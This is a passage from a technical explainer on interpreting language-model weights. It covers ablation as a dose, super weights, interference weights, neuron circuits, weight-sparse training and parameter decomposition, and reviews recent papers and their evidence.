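For most units, zero isn't a neutral value either. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models of 7 to 9 billion weights whether short statements were true or false. Imagine a neuron whose activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The neutral value is 4, halfway between them. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement doesn't just remove the information that it is true, but makes the neuron's signal more typical of a false statement than the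 false statement itself does. On the false statement, zero makes the signal for "false" stronger. Ahmad and colleagues measure this with

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the neutral value, $v$ is the value that the researcher sets, and $\Delta$ is the activation on the opposite statement minus the activation on this one. In the intact model $\lambda$ is 1, at the neutral value it is 0, and at the opposite statement's value it is −1. In the example, setting the activation to zero gives −2 on the true statement and +2 on the false one. An average over both statements could make the neuron look irrelevant.

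They then varied $\lambda$ in small steps and measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the right answer. In 68 of 81 cases, the contribution $E$ followed an approximately straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

If $a$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is −2, for example, the part contributes −1 in the intact model, +1 when the signal is neutral and +3 when it is reversed. Comparing only the intact and ablated models would suggest that the part became active to compensate. The straight line suggests that it was already opposing the signal and that its contribution changed in proportion to the signal. The slope was negative in 52 of the 68 cases.

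Rushing and Nanda had thought compensation was too noisy to have a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that it has one. Their evidence is good for the task they studied, because lines they fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at values in between. But they tested only one kind of question at one position, and the lines hold only for $\lambda$ between −1 and 1. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect in their experiment, which suggests the causes differ between tasks.

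The same experiment is also a good test of token lists. Ahmad and colleagues chose the parts by vocabulary projection, keeping those with words about truth or falsity at either end of their lists. In each model, only one or two neurons had a large effect. Replacing their activations with the values from the opposite statement removed 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. In the intact model, some of the other parts had no effect, and others reduced the preference for the right answer, whether the statement was true or false. One neuron in Llama 3 slightly lowered the margin in favour of the right answer in the intact model, although a reader of its token list would probably guess that it helps the model recognise true statements, because "lie", "lies" and "lying" are among the tokens it suppresses most.

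Attention can hide the effect of switching something off even when later layers don't compensate. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a head divides its attention equally between two positions that carry the value 1 and ignores a third that carries 0, so its output is 1. Blocking either of the first two positions moves all the attention to the other, and the output is still 1. The output changes only when both are blocked. In tests that remove one thing at a time, both positions would therefore look unimportant, and so would a weight that helps the head attend to one of them.

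Compensation matters little for the sports weight. The weight is in the last layer's MLP, so no attention or MLP layer comes after it, and only normalisation could compensate for its removal. For weights in earlier layers, compensation would make small effects even smaller. If later layers cancel 70% of a change of 0.00002 in cross-entropy, the remaining 0.000006 is probably too small to test a rule on.

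### Super weights

A large effect can be just as hard to connect with a theme. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single weight from Llama-7B, one of Meta's models, left it unable to produce sensible text. They call this a super weight. For comparison, they also removed the 7,000 largest other weights, including some larger than the super weight:

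| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the cross-entropy, so the cross-entropy rose from 1.74 to 7.10. This increase is about 13,000 times the effect of the `import` weight in the much smaller code model.

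The super weight is in the second MLP matrix of an early layer. It multiplies a neuron activation that is already unusually large, which puts an enormous value into one coordinate of the residual stream. This value stays the same through the later layers, whatever the prompt is about. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but put the enormous value back, average accuracy recovered only to about 50%, so the weight must also affect the model in some other way.

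Removing the super weight makes particular tokens more likely. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Over 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a full stop rose fivefold, and that of a comma rose tenfold. Yu and colleagues describe the super weight as suppressing such tokens.

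This is accurate as a claim about the output, but it may not describe what the weight is for. Very common words are the best guess for a model that can no longer use the context, so they could become more likely after almost any severe damage. The marker for unknown words raises a similar problem in the "war" examples. In both cases, the tokens that appear after an ablation may reflect what the rest of the model predicts without the unit, not anything the unit encodes.

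Every description of a super weight would probably fail the test for single weights. If the weight's effect is spread over nearly all positions, a rule that holds at half of them can restore only about half of the effect, and the test requires 75%.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the ablation in five models at the locations Yu and colleagues had published. Perplexity rose enormously in all five, and in one 7-billion-weight model it went from 9.6 to 42,024. The same model's accuracy on four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, because it could still often rank the right answer above three wrong ones. Multiple-choice accuracy can therefore understate the damage when an ablation destroys a model's ability to write.

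Size alone doesn't identify these weights. Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest weights from five other models and saw no measurable effect. They also ran 1,000 random Wikipedia passages through a model with about a billion weights, and the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in activation in every passage. A token list for any of these nine, made from the passages where it produced its spikes, would just reflect the word frequencies of Wikipedia.

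## Choosing a larger unit when single weights resist explanation

Super weights are rare, but ordinary large weights can also mislead. A model passes many features through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, which creates connections between unrelated features. Researchers call these connections interference weights. Some are strong but useless, and some make the model's predictions slightly worse. They are one reason to interpret a unit larger than a single weight, such as a neuron or a piece of a weight matrix, or to train a model with far fewer weights.

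### How unrelated features become connected

Consider a network that stores five features in two dimensions and only has to copy each feature from its input to its output. Each feature has a direction of length 1, and the five directions are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart. The connection from input feature $a$ to output feature $b$ is

$$U_{ab} = \sum_j d_a[j]\,d_b[j] = \cos\theta_{ab}$$

where $\theta_{ab}$ is the angle between the two directions. This is a virtual weight. The network doesn't store it as a number of its own, but it describes how strongly one feature affects another.

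Each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to its two neighbours and −0.81 to the other two. Copying requires only the five 1s, and the other 20 virtual weights exist because five directions can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions. If a single feature is present, ReLU sets the negative outputs from the −0.81s to zero, so these large weights have no effect. The 0.31s produce unwanted output for the neighbouring features. The network can prevent this by subtracting 0.31 from every output, but then the correct output falls to 0.69. Someone who ranked the virtual weights by size would find the ten useless −0.81s directly after the five that matter, and might well attribute a function to them that they don't have.

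In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a network of this kind with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Of its 10,000 virtual weights, 100 do the copying and the rest are interference. To tell them apart, the researchers measured how much the loss changed when they removed each weight. They also trained a second network from a different random start. The copying weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

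The copying weights were also larger, which would make interference easy to filter out. But when the network had to learn a more complicated set of connections, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size. The note describes all its results as preliminary and recommends low confidence in them.

### A strong connection to a word that never comes next

A year later, Turner, Wu and Batson found interference weights in a trained language model (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). The model has one layer, 2.9 million weights and a residual stream of 256 coordinates. To get clearer units than neurons, they trained a transcoder, a separate network that imitates an MLP with only a few features active at a time. They then multiplied the matrices together to get 331 million virtual weights between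 tokens, positions, features and outputs, more than 100 for every weight in the original model.

The scores in a vocabulary projection are also virtual weights. For example, a neuron's input score for a token is the virtual weight from that token to the neuron. A token may therefore rank near the top of a projected list only because of interference.

For example, after reading "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little harm because the rest of the model gives "utions" such a low score.

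The researchers scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how far the model's predictions would move without the weight, as a KL divergence. Helpfulness is the rise in cross-entropy when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to an output token, the formulas are

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p\,(1-p)\big]$$

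$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln\!\big(1-p\,(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,y\big]$$

Here $s$ is the activation at the source (1 if the source is a token that is present), $p$ is the probability that the model gives the output token, and $y$ is 1 if that token really comes next and 0 otherwise. The averages are over text. Here are two invented weights from the same token, with averages over the positions where that token occurs:

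| Virtual weight | Model's probability for the output token | How often it comes next | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.01% | never | 0.0002 | −0.00009 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% of the time | 0.02 | +0.018 |

The weight that is four times as large has a hundredth of the effect, because it raises the score of a token to which the model assigns almost no probability. In the real model, the "utions" weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size put plausible endings in capitals at the top, with "T" first and "E" second.

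A weight's size is sometimes a good guide. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text, for example, were helpful, and they pointed to Chinese punctuation and fragments of Chinese characters. Effectiveness is also an imperfect guide, since helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate levels of effectiveness. The weights in the researchers' sample were all helpful only at the very highest levels.

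Turner and colleagues hoped that removing interference would leave a model small enough to read. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised cross-entropy by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But in a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, which would mean roughly 158 million helpful weights in the whole model. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would still take about 8 million of them, almost three times the number of weights in the original model. The researchers suspect that choosing better units would help more than improving how they filter the weights.

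The sports weight contributes to the virtual weights from all 28,000 words to neuron 16. Some of these connections may be useful and others may be interference, but they all depend on the same weight, so changing it to remove the interference would also change any useful ones.

### Small circuits of ordinary neurons

The simplest larger unit is the neuron. Many researchers have given up on neurons because so many are polysemantic, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this was premature. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, which are small sets of units that together produce some behaviour.

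One of their tasks was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers", where the next word should be "like" and not "likes". Let $m$ be the score of the right verb form minus the score of the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, the researchers fixed everything outside it at its average activation and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

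where $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the units fixed. If the margin is 4.0 in the intact model, 0 with everything fixed and 3.8 with only the circuit working normally, faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model free. For a complete circuit, this second score should be close to zero.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, counting the same neuron at two positions as two units. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons. Circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features, which require training a separate network.

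Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of its neurons' activations. Circuits made of output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made of neuron activations. This fits the earlier point that features are more likely to line up with neurons than with residual-stream coordinates. It also suggests that neuron 16 would be a better unit to study than coordinate 78, whose weights the 2023 researchers pooled.

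Arora and colleagues also changed how they chose the neurons. For each one, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the singular-subject and plural-subject versions of a sentence by the gradient of $m$, treating the model's nonlinear parts as constants. This takes one backward pass, compared with ten for the usual method in their experiments.

They then traced how an instruction-following version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top prediction in the way the descriptions suggested. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. On most of 50 similar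 questions, changing just one neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

This is good evidence for those neurons, but the other 234 remain unexplained. A neuron in a small circuit may also have more than one role. For example, the neuron that responds to academic citations and Korean text could belong to a small circuit for either.

### Training a model to have few weights

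A more radical approach is to train a model whose units are easier to interpret from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that keeps only the largest weights in each matrix after every update and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with a dense model and gradually reduces the number of weights kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

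To see whether this made the models simpler, Gao's group wrote 20 small Python tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the model fixed at its average. Circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

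The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which closing mark the model predicts. The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so someone might have been able to work out what they do from the weights alone.

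A circuit for closing nested lists allowed an even better test. It estimates a list's nesting depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model did close too few brackets on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

The drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. Deleting weights from a finished model takes much less computation but may not make it easier to interpret. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning an image model made its weights more modular but its circuits larger.

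Gao's group also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small networks that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to predict the other type. They call this result preliminary.

### A readable circuit can be the wrong one

The search for small circuits has a weakness. Suppose three units contribute to the margin between the right word and a wrong one:

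| Unit | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|
| A | +3 |
| B | −3 |
| C | +1 |

The intact model has a margin of 1. A search for the smallest circuit with a margin of at least 1 could return A alone, which gives a margin of 3. Removing A from the intact model lowers the margin to −2, so A also looks necessary. But A and B cancel each other in the intact model, and an explanation based on A alone leaves out both B and C.

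Drori repeated the sparse training on simple stories and found that the circuits could be small and readable but unfaithful to the model, an objection that Turner and colleagues also cite. In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that could do a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name and "when" after one opening with a woman's. The search produced a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had never learned the task. A sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 units.

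Another test used sentences with two names, where the pronoun had to match the first. Every sentence in the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the intact model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost none because they relied on this shortcut, which the model didn't use. Some units also responded to different names in the circuit than in the intact model.

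These results are evidence against the search method, but not against sparse training. Drori also replaced removed units with zero rather than their average because this gave smaller circuits, and later thought that averages might have been more faithful. Gao's group had already acknowledged that their test of faithfulness was imperfect. They had also checked that removing a circuit ruined the model's performance on its task, but unit A would pass that check too. The experiment with long lists is more convincing because it tested a new prediction on the complete model.

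Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) had mixed results with their own sparse model in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. On two of four tasks, removing the circuits they found had almost no effect or improved performance. But these results are weak evidence about the sparsest models from Gao's group, in which 99.9% of the weights were zero, because only about 68% of the weights in the layers of Yan and Huang's model were zero.

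### Splitting weights into pieces

The third option is to leave the model as it is and split its weights into parts. In Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, researchers from the company Goodfire and their collaborators do this with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. They write every weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, which they call subcomponents, plus a remainder:

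$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta, \qquad W[i,j] = \sum_c U_c[i]\,V_c[j] + \Delta[i,j]$$

Each piece reads one direction of its input, $V_c$, and writes one direction to its output, $U_c$. In the second formula, a single weight is the sum of contributions from these pieces. A weight of 0.05 might be made up of 0.04 from a piece that matters in sports text, 0.03 from one that matters for dates, and −0.02 from a third.

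This resembles singular value decomposition, but there can be more pieces than the matrix has dimensions, and they don't have to be at right angles. What determines the pieces is their effect on the model's predictions. The method looks for pieces with these properties:

1. Together with the remainder, the pieces add up to the original weights. Training keeps the remainder small.
2. The model needs only a few pieces at any position. A second network estimates an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every piece at every position, and training penalises high values.
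3. Any combination of unimportant pieces can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the prediction much.
4. Each piece does as little as possible. An extra penalty on pieces that are important very often encourages the method to split a piece that does several jobs.

To enforce the third property, the method multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$ and runs the model with

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,U_c V_c^{\top} + m_\Delta\,\Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1,\quad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1$$

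A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can be scaled by any multiplier from 0 to 1. Training penalises the KL divergence between the altered and the original predictions. Some multipliers are random, and others come from an adversary, a procedure that searches for the combination that damages the predictions most.

This deals with the problem of units A and B. Removing both leaves the margin unchanged, so a method that always removed all the unimportant pieces together could classify both as unimportant. Here, the adversary could remove B and keep A, which would raise the margin by 3, so the method has to count both as important.

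### How well the pieces hold up

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million weights, leaving out its embedding and output matrices. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 were ever important enough to count as live. On average, about 205 of these were important at each position. Allowing up to four times as many pieces didn't increase the number of live ones, which suggests the number reflects something about the model. With transcoders, by contrast, a larger dictionary tends to split broad features into narrower ones.

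The cross-entropy on held-out text depends on which pieces are present:

| Version of the model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All pieces, no remainder | 2.72 |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

Together, the pieces reproduce the model almost perfectly, but using only the important ones raises the loss to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

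The adversary does far more damage. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, the KL divergence from the original model is already considerable, at 0.83. It reaches 3.8 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160, when the predictions have little in common with the original ones. The adversary alters only pieces that the method marked as at least partly unimportant, so that label is correct for typical combinations but not for all of them.

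The researchers don't think complete resistance would be desirable, because an adversary can also add up random interference from pieces the model isn't using. They don't know how much resistance is enough. As a practical standard, they suggest that the decomposition should withstand the changes someone intends to make.

To check whether the pieces had coherent themes, Bushnaq's group used an intruder test with a language model as judge. The pieces did about as well as features from transcoders trained one layer at a time, and better than those from transcoders trained on the model's final output. However, the pieces scored much worse when the researchers included importances below 0.1. Excluding these seems reasonable, since it barely affects the cross-entropy.

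One piece in an attention layer shows why importance can be more informative than activation. It activates strongly on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is". Its role, like that of the weight for closing quotation marks, depends on earlier text that a token list leaves out.

The researchers also used the pieces to show how misleading a small circuit can be. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search without an adversary found six pieces that raised this to 0.895 with everything else removed. The six suggest a simple explanation, in which some carry the information that a princess is female and others detect that a pronoun is likely after "lost". But when an adversary could partly restore the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search with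 the adversary kept 150 pieces, and even then the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443. Removing one of the six pieces from the original model changed its top prediction to "his", so the six are probably part of the mechanism, though far from all of it.

Arora's circuits of neurons could have a similar problem. The researchers fixed all the other neurons at once, either at their averages or at zero, and didn't test them at partial strengths or in combinations chosen by an adversary. The risk is probably smaller because they ranked neurons by their individual effects rather than searching for the highest-scoring combination.

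It isn't clear how well the decomposition works on other models. When Yan and colleagues applied it to one matrix of GPT-2, it didn't reproduce the matrix's effect closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits, so they had to replace part of its training objective. Their own method also splits a matrix into pieces, but each piece reads from and writes to only a few coordinates. It needed less than 1% as much data as the methods they compared it with, and they applied it to a single matrix of a 27-billion-weight model. They gave much less evidence that the pieces have readable themes. Of six highly ranked pieces from a circuit for comparing numbers, four seemed to concern numbers or quantities.

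### Editing the emoticons

If a label correctly describes what a piece does, changing the piece should have predictable effects. Bushnaq's group tested this on a piece in the third layer's second MLP matrix that seemed to respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They expected that changing what this piece writes would change how the model completes emoticons but not how it treats other colons.

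They chose the letter "o", which makes a surprised face when it follows a colon. The piece contributes $U_c V_c^{\top}$ to the matrix. They left the reading direction $V_c$ unchanged and made $U_c$ point along the output matrix's vector for "o", with a sign and size that made "o" much more likely whenever the piece was active. (The paper describes this both as replacing $U_c$ and as adding to it.) The edit required no training, and the edited model predicted surprised faces, with limited changes elsewhere.

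For comparison, the researchers trained small additions to the same matrix to produce the same behaviour. With 10 training examples, these additions disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed the rest of the text more. With 947 examples, they disturbed both less. The researchers say they picked this behaviour because several pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons, so other edits may not work as well.

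The edit is a stronger test than a themed list because it could easily have failed. If the piece had also responded to colons before lists or in times of day, the model would have started writing "o" there too. But the researchers changed what the piece writes, so the result supports only the part of the label that describes when the piece is active, not the part that describes what it originally contributed to the prediction.

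### When to stop

It makes sense to start with the smallest unit and move to a larger one only when the smaller one fails a test.

A single weight is a large enough unit if switching it off has a measurable effect and a short rule predicts where that effect occurs in held-out text. In weight-sparse models, enough weights meet both conditions to make single weights worth testing routinely. In dense models, so few do that it's usually better to start with neurons, unless there is a particular reason to suspect one weight.

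A neuron is a large enough unit if one description fits its activations, including moderate ones, in several kinds of text, and if switching it off changes the predictions you would expect from that description. The effect should also be larger than that of switching off other neurons in the same layer. Using neurons requires no extra training or approximation because they are already part of the model.

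If the neuron responds to several unrelated things, or if the behaviour is spread over many neurons or attention heads, the next step is to decompose the weights into pieces. A piece is worth labelling only if all the pieces together reproduce the model's predictions and that piece's role stays the same when supposedly unimportant pieces are present at random strengths. Ideally, someone should also predict the effect of editing the piece, then edit it and check the prediction.

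For the sports weight, this would mean testing weight 3278 first and then neuron 16. If both tests failed, the next step would be to decompose the model's matrices, which are small enough that this would take fairly little computation. The weight's value might turn out to be the sum of one piece for sport, another for dates and a third for something else, in which case the weight would not encode a single theme.
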